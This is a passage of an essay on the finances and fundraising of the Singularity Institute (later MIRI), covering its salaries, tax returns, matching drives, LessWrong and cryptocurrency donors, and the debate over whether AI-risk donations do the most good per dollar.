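Some readers were not satisfied with Reinhart's work and asked whether contractors could still reach such large sums. One wanted the Institute to publish the police report and the contractor's agreement. Another argued that one failure of financial control makes further failures more likely. A third found it embarrassing that an organisation devoted to protecting humanity had not protected itself from such a common crime. The theft gave donors a fair reason to doubt the Institute's management, especially as a newcomer had found the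 problem after about two months, but it was not evidence about the quality of the Institute's research.

### What the Institute cost to run

In February 2011 the staff gave Karnofsky approximate yearly salaries for four full-time employees:

- Yudkowsky earned $80,000.
- Vassar earned $60,000.
- Labenz, the chief operating officer, earned $50,000.
- Anna Salamon, a researcher, earned $36,000.

The Singularity Institute's salaries came to $226,000 a year, and its fellowship programme cost about $15,000 a month, or $180,000 a year. The Institute housed and fed the fellows while they did research, and paid three people in the programme a further $1,500 a month each. Salaries and fellowships together made up about $406,000 of the $500,000 that the staff said they spent in a year.

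The tax return for 2010 gives a higher figure, $644,669. The Summit accounts for almost all of the difference. If the conference cost about as much as the $158,891 it brought in, the Institute spent about $486,000 on everything else, which is close to what the staff told Karnofsky.

ProPublica's figures for the last three years of the period show how quickly the budget then grew.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
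|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | $756,002 | $664,211 | $1,006,055 |
| Programme income | $158,891 | $282,134 | $295,086 |
| Sale of assets | $0 | $0 | $332,324 |
| Total income | $914,898 | $946,356 | $1,633,946 |
| Spending | $644,669 | $955,744 | $1,314,099 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $439,831 | $430,443 | $752,290 |

Spending doubled in two years, but donations rose by only a third. The Institute covered the gap with more programme income and, in 2012, with the sale of assets. Without that sale it would have lost about $12,500 that year.

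Reinhart had urged the Institute to save enough to run for a year, so that it could survive a drop in donations or hire a good researcher at short notice. The Institute did not save that much. At the end of 2010, its net assets would have covered about eight months of spending at that year's rate. By the end of 2012 it had $312,000 more, but its costs had grown faster than its savings, so its net assets would have covered about seven months at the 2012 rate.

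The Institute also still depended heavily on one donor. Its staff told Karnofsky that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which was between 36% and 50% of the total. If he had stopped giving, the Institute could have run on its savings for some months before having to replace his donations or cut its work sharply.

The Institute had found a rich donor, as the plan of 2000 envisaged, but had not reached the scale that Yudkowsky wanted. He had hoped to complete the AI by 2010, but the Institute's income that year was still within the range he had set for one or two small software projects. The staff told Karnofsky that an attempt to build a safe superhuman AI could cost several million dollars a year once they had the right team and theory. Foundations had also not become the early source of money that Yudkowsky had predicted.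 Reinhart's draft suggested that volunteers could find suitable grants and write the applications, as Yudkowsky had proposed eleven years earlier.

### What the tax returns showed, and what they left out

A few wealthy people supplied most of the Institute's money, and Reinhart warned that losing any major donor would force it to reduce its work. Before he opened the returns, he had expected a broad base of small donors, mostly futurism enthusiasts and readers of LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky had founded. He had also wrongly expected that the Institute and its conference were losing money and that Yudkowsky's salary was about $70,000.

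The Institute did have small donors. MIRI later counted 4,488 distinct donors since its founding, ten of whom had given at least $500,000 each. Those ten included the Thiel Foundation and two other early backers, Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans. The number of donors is therefore a poor guide to how much the organisation depended on a few of them. One page that the Institute used to collect gifts through Facebook had raised only $9,606 by spring 2011, equal to about 1% of the Institute's donations for 2010, although many small donors gave in other ways.

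Tax returns are good evidence of a charity's overall finances because charities have to report even unflattering facts. Reinhart could tell from eight returns whether income covered spending, how much the officers earned, how large the reserves were and how much had been stolen. He could also name large donors because the 2009 return listed major gifts from several earlier years, but his list was incomplete, and he had to ask the Institute about Thiel's 2006 gift and take the 2010 gifts from its website.

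The details in the returns are less reliable. The Institute's 2006 return gave an opening balance of $95,105, but the 2005 return implied that it should have been $165,284. Reinhart concluded that no money was missing and that the 2005 return had left some programme spending out of the balance. The 2009 return listed $83,934 of spending on Yudkowsky's writing, which Reinhart counted as a payment on top of his salary until Yudkowsky corrected him. Yudkowsky also explained that the $95,550 reported as his pay was too high because the payroll company had included his wages for January 2010. If that figure covered thirteen months, his yearly salary was about $88,200, though a donor who saw only the return would have thought he had received a pay rise.

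The Institute spread the cost of the 2007 Summit over several parts of its return, so readers could not easily compare it with ticket income. Reinhart asked for a fuller breakdown of programme spending than the law required. In April 2011, the latest return he could get covered 2009, so he could not check his impression that the number of donors had grown since then.

The Institute's tax returns were least informative about its research. Reinhart judged its use of money "highly efficient" because it paid modest salaries, avoided overspending and offered more programmes each year, but an organisation can do all of that and still produce nothing of value. He acknowledged part of the problem, asking how donors would verify the worth of the core research in later years. He decided to give more than he had pledged, and advised other donors to ask the staff what they would do with extra money,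 since tax returns don't include that information.

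## Fundraising drives and the donors they were aimed at

The Singularity Institute raised much of its money in short drives, in which richer supporters usually promised to match each gift. Its summer 2011 drive raised $250,000, equal to 38% of the donations it reported for that year. Its summer 2012 drive raised $300,000, equal to 30% of that year's reported donations.

### How a matching drive works

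1. One or more backers pledge to add a set amount, usually a dollar, for each dollar that other people give.
2. The backers set a limit, such as $125,000, beyond which they add nothing.
3. The charity announces a deadline, often a few weeks away.
4. The charity shows the running total on a progress bar, so that donors can see how much of the match is left.
5. When the drive ends, the backers pay the amount that donors have claimed.

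A careful donor would also want to know what happens to unclaimed matching funds. If the backers give them to the charity anyway, the match serves only as advertising, because other people's donations do not affect how much the backers give. In its appeals for the winters of 2010 and 2012, the Institute did not explain what would happen to unclaimed funds.

### The Institute's drives

Peter Thiel backed the first large drive, which Timelines Wiki calls the 2006 Singularity Challenge. The table shows the drives up to when the Institute changed its name. For matched drives, it includes gifts only up to the matching limit.

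| Drive | Dates | From donors | From backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel | 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Tallinn-Evans | 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Summer 2011 | 22 July to 31 August 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Winter 2011 | 27 December 2011 to 20 February 2012 | $143,049 | No match advertised |
| Summer 2012 | Reached its limit on 29 July 2012 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
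| Winter 2012 | 6 December 2012 to 20 January 2013 | $115,000 | $115,000 |

Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans, the head of a mobile app start-up, funded the second drive (MIRI, *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, 2010). More than a dozen backers funded the next one, including Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, and the start-up Quixey (MIRI, *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, 2011).

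The Institute's 2011 summer drive reached its limit two days early, according to MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011). In *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success*, a discussion on LessWrong, a donor recalled seeing a total of less than $30,000 about two weeks before the end. If that is right, more than three-quarters of the money arrived in the last two weeks.

The drive at the end of 2011 was harder. The Institute asked for $100,000 by 20 January to pay for a new website, research papers and a bigger Singularity Summit. Louie Helm reposted the appeal on LessWrong as *Singularity Institute $100,000 end-of-year fundraiser only 20% filled so far*. One reader pointed out that the Summit usually covered its own costs, so whether it took place did not depend on extra donations. Another told donors to read Karnofsky's early 2011 interview with the Institute's staff, who said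 they had no immediate plans for new money.

Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, replied that the interview was out of date and that the Institute had since published a strategic plan. Helm denied that Karnofsky had interviewed the Institute at all, saying that Karnofsky had met only someone who ran a summer programme. Karnofsky answered that Michael Vassar, then the Institute's president, had arranged the meeting, and that Vassar and the chief operating officer had both corrected the notes before publication. The Institute was therefore responsible for the impression the interview gave, although its plans had since changed.

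MIRI's 2011-2012 winter drive ran a month past its deadline and raised $143,048.84 from 101 people, an average of about $1,416, according to *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012). The total was more than donors had needed to give to claim the whole match in either of the previous two drives. MIRI could evidently raise such sums without a match, though it needed 56 days.

By the winter of 2012 the Singularity Institute had sold the Summit, but it put most of the proceeds into a separate fund for a future research team and still needed donations for its running costs. Staff also extended the deadline for that winter's matching drive, from 5 to 20 January, and donors then gave enough to use up the matching funds.

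### Futurists and LessWrong readers

The Institute's first audience was transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. In 2005, the year Thiel's match began, it sponsored a transhumanist conference in Caracas and gave a talk at another on life extension.

Five years later it was also addressing people who wanted their donations to do as much good as possible. Michael Anissimov wrote the appeal that LessWrong readers discussed in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*. After setting out the terms of the match, he asked whether readers were interested in "optimal philanthropy" and described an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. He quoted Tallinn, who expected machines to replace humans as the dominant power on Earth this century and thought there would be only one chance to get the change right.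 Tallinn said he had found nobody on his side of the world who took the problem as seriously. Because he was a founder of Skype, his endorsement probably carried weight with other technology entrepreneurs.

LessWrong readers responded by posting how much they had given. Early in the drive, one donor noticed that gifts announced in the discussion made up about $6,700 of the $8,500 shown on the progress bar, or 79%. Students gave $100 and one reader sent a cheque for $13,200. Other readers upvoted these comments, which raised the donors' "karma", the site's public score for each member.

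Readers joked about the price of karma. One calculated a rate of $32 a point, by which the $13,200 cheque should have earned more than 400 points rather than the five it had received. At one stage in the winter 2012 drive, a $20,000 gift had earned 27 points, a $250 gift 13, and a $20 gift accompanied by a joke nine. Another reader defended these rates, arguing that if approval can persuade people to give but doesn't affect how much they give, the best policy is to reward every donation.

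Public giving could also put pressure on people to give more than they could afford. One man donated $2,700, the entire balance of his bank account, and another $850 later. He explained that he also had shares, a secure job and relatives who would help him, but readers went on to debate whether somebody without these should do the same. One of them valued the gift at 27 units of benefit and assumed a 3% chance that the donor would lose his job and suffer hardship worth −300:

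0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300 = 17.19

That reader valued keeping the money at only 0.97. An opponent replied that eviction and ruined credit could be far worse than that. If the hardship is valued at −900, the result falls to −0.81 and the donor should keep the money. The answer depended almost entirely on a number the first reader had made up.

Some LessWrong donors gave as much as the Institute's established backers. The reader who gave $20,000 in the winter of 2012 had already given $110,000 that year, a total equal to about 13% of the Institute's 2012 donations. A donor on an ordinary income admitted trying to overtake Tallinn on the Institute's list of top donors but falling further behind.

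Yudkowsky wrote during the same drive that he had spent years trying other ways to build up the Institute before LessWrong started to work, and that he knew of no good way to increase its funding without people trained in rational thinking. Muehlhauser agreed that supporters who came through an interest in rationality were, on average, more useful than those who came through transhumanism. But he listed Thiel, Evans and Rick Schwall, another regular donor, as exceptions, so some of the most valuable backers had come through transhumanism.

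### Readers of fiction

In February 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. According to Timelines Wiki, at least four of MIRI's major donors in 2013 had discovered the organisation through it. A LessWrong reader wondered whether an announcement about new chapters had caused the late rush of gifts in summer 2011. Nobody in the discussion had the dates to check this, and the deadline alone could explain the rush.

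The Institute also reached science-fiction fans who had never heard of it. Gizmodo's *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously* asked readers to give $1 each through Philanthroper, a donation site that the article's author ran. The Institute would receive 99 cents of each dollar, and the author promised that gifts made that day would be doubled. Even if 10,000 readers had donated, they would have raised only $9,900 before the match, but a few might later have become regular donors.

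### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency made some people with similar interests suddenly rich, and their gifts were soon larger than anything the early drives had raised. Timelines Wiki records these donations to MIRI:

- In January 2014 Jed McCaleb, who created Ripple, gave $500,000 in its currency, XRP.
- In December 2017 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $763,970 in its currency, ether. This was about 30% of a drive that raised more than $2.5 million.
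- In May 2021 MIRI received $15.6 million in MakerDAO tokens, of which it could spend no more than $2.5 million a year, and $4.4 million in ether from Buterin.

Buterin gave far more that year to the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with existential risk, donating Shiba Inu tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Cryptocurrency gifts rise and fall with the market. MIRI's December drive raised $951,817 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI attributed the 2019 fall partly to lower cryptocurrency prices, but also to its policy of keeping research private, a shortage of matching offers, and a belief among donors that it no longer needed the money as much. Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 then allowed it to stop running drives until 2025.

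### Does a match double a gift?

A one-for-one match doubles the value of a gift only if the backer would otherwise have done nothing useful with the money. Let D be the gift, m the match rate and a the value of a dollar in the backer's alternative use, compared with a dollar at this charity. The gift then adds

D + mD(1 − a).

Suppose that a donor gives $1,000 and the backer adds $1,000.

| What the backer would otherwise have done | Change for this charity | Change for another charity | Value of the $1,000 gift |
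|---|---|---|---|
| Given the money to this charity anyway | +$1,000 | None | $1,000 |
| Given it to a charity half as effective | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | $1,500 |
| Given it to a charity just as effective | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Given it to a charity twice as effective | +$2,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Kept it | +$2,000 | None | $2,000 |

The last row assumes that the donor sees no value in whatever the backer would otherwise have spent the money on. In the row above it, the donor's $1,000 has drawn $1,000 away from a charity that would have done twice as much with it, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

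Karnofsky's organisation, GiveWell, guessed in late 2011 that most backers of donation matches would have given the money anyway. GiveWell's *Why you shouldn’t let “donation matching” affect your giving* calls such offers "illusory matching". GiveWell could have offered one itself, because donors already planning six-figure gifts would have relabelled them as matching funds if asked, but it thought this would be dishonest. It accepted that some backers give only if others do, to influence where other people's money goes. It advised donors to ignore these matches too, because responding to them encourages more backers to attach conditions to their gifts.

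Readers disagreed. One argued that the backer pays in full for this influence and that small donors benefit from the backer's research into the charity. Another, who regularly offered matches, said successful ones had led him to give more than he had planned. Part of the match was therefore new money, which puts his case between the first and last rows of the table.

Guy Srinivasan, one of the Institute's backers in summer 2011, tried to make his matching money truly depend on other people's donations by saying he would spend any unclaimed part on partying. He admitted that this felt somewhat like extortion. GiveWell agreed and replied that if enough donors ignored such threats, backers would have no reason to make them and would simply give the money.

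Srinivasan was unusual among the donors who offered matches. Evans backed at least three of the Institute's drives. Rob Zahra and Brian Cartmell, who backed the summer 2011 drive, had given a combined $198,000 in 2007. Donors with such a record would probably have given much of the money without a match, so most small donors' gifts brought in little extra from them.

A gift also brings in no extra matching money if other donors would have claimed the whole match without it. Every matched drive in the earlier table reached its limit. Even if the backer would have kept any unclaimed money, a donor who sees a 20% chance that the drive will fall short should expect a $1,000 gift to add $1,200 ($1,000 + 0.2 × $1,000).

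GiveWell changed its donation-matching policy in 2020, after four backers had put up $250,000 for a podcast advertising campaign and 740 new donors had claimed all of it. It planned to check each backer's giving history, accept only money that the backer would not otherwise have given to GiveWell or its recommended charities, and return any money that other donors did not match. Jeff Kaufman, whose wife was on GiveWell's board, objected in *GiveWell Donation Matching* that the policy rewarded backers for threatening to spend their money badly. In *The Counterfactual Validity of Donation Matching*, he suggested counting a match only if the backer will match gifts to any charity. Some employers do this for their staff, but none of the Institute's matching drives would have met the rule.

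### What a match does to donors

Offers to match donations can raise more money even when they don't double the effect of each donation. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, a 2007 paper by the economists Dean Karlan and John List, describes a field experiment on whether match offers increase giving. Karlan and List sent letters to more than 50,000 previous donors to an American political nonprofit. A third received an ordinary appeal. The rest were offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given, with the rate chosen at random.

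The offer of a match made people 22% more likely to give and increased the money raised per letter by 19%, not counting the match itself. Higher match rates worked no better than one for one. If donors had been responding to how much good each dollar would do, a three-for-one match should have attracted more of them. They seem to have responded to there being a match at all, perhaps because it made giving seem urgent or showed that somebody else trusted the charity.

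If the same 19% increase had applied to the Tallinn-Evans drive, donors would have given about $105,000 without the match, and the offer would have brought in another $20,000. LessWrong readers may have responded differently from people answering political mail, and some only gave earlier than they had planned. One had just made a yearly donation when the drive began, and promised to make the next year's donation before the match closed.

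### The drives of 2025 and 2026

In December 2025 MIRI told donors that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match the first $1.6 million in donations one for one, and that MIRI would receive only as much of the grant as donors had matched. The Fund supports many other AI safety groups, so it would probably have given them any unclaimed money. A donor who thought those groups were 80% as effective as MIRI should have valued a matched $1,000 gift at $1,200 at most.

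In its 2025 fundraiser, MIRI hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors, or $8.4 million if the drive went very well. About 350 people gave $1,802,437, and more than half of them were new donors. Matching funds brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of MIRI's main target including the match. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 71% of the money arrived on or after Christmas Day, and nearly a third on 31 December alone. MIRI suggested that a fall in cryptocurrency prices may have reduced the total.

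Donors exceeded the match limit by $202,437, so the Fund would have paid the same amount without any single gift smaller than that. Nobody could have known this in December. MIRI's first count, in January, was just over $1.6 million, and the total rose later as cheques and other delayed payments came in.

The Fund also matched donations to AI Safety Camp, which helps people start research careers in the field. In an appeal that ran until 31 March 2026, the Camp offered one-for-one matching, with up to $50,000 in matching funds remaining. Donors had to email a receipt and agree to let the Fund contact them to confirm that their gifts qualified. These checks protected the Fund against ineligible claims, but did not show donors where the $50,000 would go if they didn't give.

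In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraising drive, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Together they gave about seven times as much as everyone who had donated in December. The anonymous gift was close to the $2.8 million that MIRI still seemed to need by its January count. If the donor chose the sum to fill that gap, the smaller December gifts mainly reduced what the donor had to pay. But those gifts may also have encouraged the larger donors to give.

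## The argument that reducing AI risk does the most good per dollar

Many AI safety appeals rest on a claim that few other charities make, which is that a dollar given to them does more good than a dollar given to anything else. The argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, so the stakes are enormous.
2. The probability of such a disaster is not tiny.
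3. Money can lower that probability.
4. Few other people are paying for this work, so each extra dollar has a large effect.
5. A dollar spent on reducing AI risk therefore does more good than a dollar spent elsewhere.

The last step compares reducing AI risk with other causes, so it needs numbers. Even if AI is dangerous and nonprofits make it less so, a donor could still do more good by buying mosquito nets.

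### How the argument developed

The Singularity Institute at first stressed the benefits AI could bring. In *Why Work Toward the Singularity?*, Yudkowsky argued that a good Singularity would end disease and poverty. *Writing feedback requested*, a student essay posted on LessWrong, concluded that anti-poverty activists such as the philosopher Thomas Pogge should work towards a good Singularity instead. The Institute later put the danger first. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the Institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

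The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a much larger measure of the stakes. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He assumed 10¹³ stars, each powering computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and 10¹⁷ operations a second to simulate one human mind:

10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at a time

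Bostrom estimates that every second of delay in settling the supercluster means about 10²⁹ fewer lives, if each mind lives for a century. His more cautious estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans around each star, is still more than ten trillion fewer lives per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than faster technology, although these figures seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny part of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. He calculated that cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He addressed this conclusion to utilitarians who want to maximise total well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, later writers often use his title to mean the loss from extinction,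 although he coined it for the loss from delay.

Anna Salamon made the argument in dollar terms at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that she assumed a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives affected. It called such estimates "especially silly" in this setting. In the discussion of an appeal by the Singularity Institute (2011), a reader quoted her result: "Per $100 of funding, also something like 800 lives." At that rate of eight lives per dollar, $10 million would save 80 million lives in expectation. If only the 7 billion count, that would require cutting the risk by 1.1 percentage points, about a sixth of the assumed 7%, which is a great deal to expect from $10 million.

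One reader promised to give to the Institute if the figure was right. Another thought that any rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Salamon had warned her audience not to trust the calculation too much, but said the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the claim that it seemed robust and said that her estimate had fallen but was still high.

*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* reached a similar answer by a different method. Its author assumed that AI poses a 10% risk, and that 100 good papers costing $100,000 each would persuade 30% of researchers to take safety seriously. Each dollar would then cut the risk by three in a billion, which the author converted into a little over two lives. The correct figure for a population of 7 billion is 21 lives. The author distrusted the model because even two lives per dollar seemed too high.

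Effective altruists later organised the argument under three headings: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Each is a ratio, and multiplying them gives the good done per dollar:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ % increase in funding) × (% increase in funding ÷ dollars)

If AI has a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If doubling the field's funding would cut that loss by 1%, the extra money would save 8 million lives in expectation. This would cost $1.25 a life if the field now spends $10 million a year, but $125 a life if it spends $1 billion. The Institute's claim in 2011 that nobody else was dedicated to the problem was therefore an argument for giving to the Institute, and the field's growth since then has weakened that argument.

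Nonprofits still use these headings. MacAskill's *Better Futures* applies them to making the future go well, rather than only preventing extinction. Forethought, which published that series, tells donors that research into "extremely neglected and important topics" has a surprisingly strong record, and cites early work on AI risk by Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. These examples are some evidence that such research is tractable, but a fair test would also count research on neglected topics that produced nothing useful.

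### What it costs to save a life

The basic calculation is

lives saved per dollar = lives at stake × reduction in risk ÷ cost.

Suppose a $10 million project lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000. It saves 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at $12.50 each. If there is only a 1% chance that the project works, the expected number of people saved falls to 8,000, at $1,250 each.

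GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for mosquito nets. The AI project would still do about three to four times as much good per dollar as these charities. It would only match them if its chance of working were between 0.23% and 0.36%, depending on the charity.

GiveWell's charities mainly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, so counting years of life rather than lives narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Bostrom assumed that extinction would cost each living person about 40 years, so $1,250 a life comes to about $31 a year of life. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) uses about $100 a year of life as the benchmark for the best work in global health.

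The important difference is that researchers have tested nets and malaria medicine in many good studies, whereas the 0.01 points and the 1% in this example are made up.

Counting future generations changes the result enormously. In a 2013 paper that Thorstad discusses, Bostrom supposed that Earth would support a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10¹⁶ future lives. The table shows the cost per life for the same $10 million project.

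| Chance that the project works | Counting 8 billion living people | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $12.50 | $0.00001 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $0.001 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.25 billion | $1,000 |

For a donor who counts only living people, the choice between the AI project and bed nets depends on whether the project's chance of success is nearer 1% or 0.1%. If the donor also counts 10¹⁶ future lives, they would choose the AI project even if that chance were one in 100 million.

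### Pascal's mugging

Critics see that last result as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic to harm a vast number of people if refused. However unlikely the story is, the stranger can name a number of victims so large that paying has the higher expected value, so anyone who follows such calculations strictly can be exploited by a liar.

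Karnofsky applied the comparison to the Singularity Institute in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). He said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figures, but he had no idea how likely the Institute was to succeed and no way to assign a probability low enough to justify refusing. He also complained that the case for such charities sounded equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the staff.

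Nick Beckstead, a philosopher, replied that many sensible actions have only a tiny chance of changing the outcome. A voter in an American swing state has about a one-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, but people don't consider voting a mugging. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. He admitted the analogy was imperfect, since millions of people vote and few were working on existential risk.

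The reply answers the charge of irrationality but doesn't show that the donation is the best one available. One-billionth of today's 8 billion people is eight lives, and GiveWell's charities could save that many for between $28,000 and $44,000. If Beckstead's donor gives more than that over a lifetime, the case for AI safety depends on counting future generations or on the donation having a larger effect.

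Most supporters think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely, unlike the mugger's story, but the chance that one person's gift will prevent it is tiny. In the worked example with a 1% chance of success, $1,000 buys a one-in-10-billion chance of preventing extinction. A donor can still investigate whether the project is sensible, which is impossible with a claim to magic powers.

### Karnofsky's case against taking the estimates literally

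Karnofsky developed his objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He argued that a rough estimate deserves less weight than a well-grounded one, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high. Donors who ignore this give charities a reason to advertise large theoretical benefits and disclose little about their results.

He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, accounts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. By that method, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

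The same idea, a Bayesian adjustment, applies to charities. The donor starts with a prior, a belief about how much good such actions usually do, and moves from it towards the new estimate only as far as the estimate is reliable. Karnofsky used a bell-shaped prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an estimate of X has an error with standard deviation s, the adjusted value is

X ÷ (1 + s²).

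An estimate of 10 is adjusted to 5 if its error is 1, and to about 0.1 if its error is 10. If the error is always as large as the estimate, the adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1), which shrinks as the claim grows. A claim of 100 is then adjusted to about 0.01, so a mugger gains nothing by threatening more people. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell.

A donor's answer to Pascal's mugger depends on the shape of their prior, meaning how likely they think effects of different sizes are before they see any evidence. Under a bell curve, enormous effects are practically impossible, but some charities are hundreds of times better than others. Karnofsky allowed for this by noting that the same method works on the logarithms of the effects, in which case the donor compares charities by how many times better one is than another.

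The table gives the middle value of a donor's belief after adjusting for the $12.50 estimate, compared with GiveWell's best charities. That estimate is 400 times better than $5,000 a life, and the donor's starting belief is assumed to be uncertain by a factor of ten either way.

| Typical error in the $12.50 estimate | Donor first expected the project to equal GiveWell's best | Donor first expected it to be a hundredth as good |
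|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 20 times as good | Twice as good |
| Factor of 100 | 3.3 times as good | One-twelfth as good |
| Factor of 1,000 | 1.8 times as good | One thirty-fifth as good |

The adjustment always shrinks the advantage, but whether it reverses the ranking depends on the donor's starting point. Karnofsky conceded that starting points are hard to justify, because nobody knows whether to compare a charity with others of its kind, with all charities or with all attempts to do good. His argument shows that $12.50 shouldn't be presented as a fact, but not that AI safety is a worse use of money than nets.

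### Thorstad's criticisms

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully and that donors should maximise expected value. He disputes how much future a donation can save. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a model in which every century of human life has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) ÷ r.

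The future is worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% per century, but almost a thousand if it is 0.1%. People who say that humanity is in great danger therefore imply that it probably has little time left, which reduces the value of saving it once. In this model, even removing all the risk from the present century is worth no more than v, because the survivors face the same danger in the next.

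Thorstad's model gives the $10 million project a far smaller benefit than the figure of 10¹⁶ lives does. If each century has a 20% risk and 8 billion lives, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 4 million lives in expectation, at $2.50 each. Counting future generations then makes the project five times as good, rather than a million times. The model doesn't change the original estimate of $12.50 per life, which counted only people now alive.

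Supporters can restore the larger figures if humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which the risk falls to a very low level and stays there. Thorstad calculated the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
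| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts that the danger will be so brief or the later safety so complete. Technology created the present risks, and future technology will be more powerful. He finds little reason to expect people to become wise enough to offset this. However, he sets aside the argument that matters most to AI safety donors, which is that a well-designed superintelligence could manage the other dangers. If that is right, making AI safe would lower every later risk as well.

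*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a 5% to 10% chance of lasting safety is enough to keep the value of reducing risk high. A 5% chance of the best case in the table is worth eight centuries, 80 times the value in Thorstad's basic model. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) starts from a possible future of 10⁵² people, so many that even a slight chance of that future would outweigh Thorstad's corrections. This argument supports the conclusion by relying again on tiny chances of vast rewards, so it will not persuade anyone worried about Pascal's mugging.

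*Three mistakes* examines particular calculations, such as Bostrom's claim that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this means a one-in-100-million chance of humanity surviving for the full billion years. Even that chance would require bringing the risk per century below about two in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20% that many of Bostrom's readers fear. No present donor could come close to achieving this seemingly trivial reduction.

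The paper also reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes. The most favourable version put the cost at between $0.125 and $5 per year of life. Thorstad added a 20% risk per century from all causes and assumed that the programme would help only in the present century. This raised the cost to between $250 and $1,000 per year of life, above his $100 benchmark. The calculation concerns biological risks and includes future people, so it doesn't show what AI safety work costs per year of life. It does show how much an estimate can depend on risks the project doesn't reduce.

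### Work that might do harm

The argument also assumes that donations reduce the risk. A reader of GiveWell's 2010 post asked what would happen if a charity trying to prevent extinction caused it. This worry is reasonable given the history of the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. In 2001 its donors were paying for an attempt to build a superhuman AI, and MIRI now wants governments to prevent such attempts.

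Safety research can also speed up AI development. Safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, which made chatbots more useful and so easier to sell. A reader of Hazem's *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (2026) argued that nobody should start a career in the field without a theory of why earlier safety work did harm and how to avoid repeating that harm.

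Suppose the $10 million project has a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a 0.5% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected cost per life saved doubles, from $1,250 to $2,500. If the chance of harm is 0.9%, the cost is $12,500, and if it exceeds 1%, the project would be expected to cause more deaths than it prevents. Counting future generations doesn't change that, because it multiplies the harm as much as the benefit.

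Supporters reply that a donor needs only a reduction in risk on average, not certainty, and that ignoring the danger also has consequences. Both points are sound, but a donor still needs good reasons to think that a particular project helps more than it hurts, and high stakes are not evidence of that. Some projects are also more likely to do harm than others. An evaluation group that measures dangerous abilities, for example, is less likely to speed up AI than a laboratory that makes models more capable in order to study them.

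### Estimates since 2024

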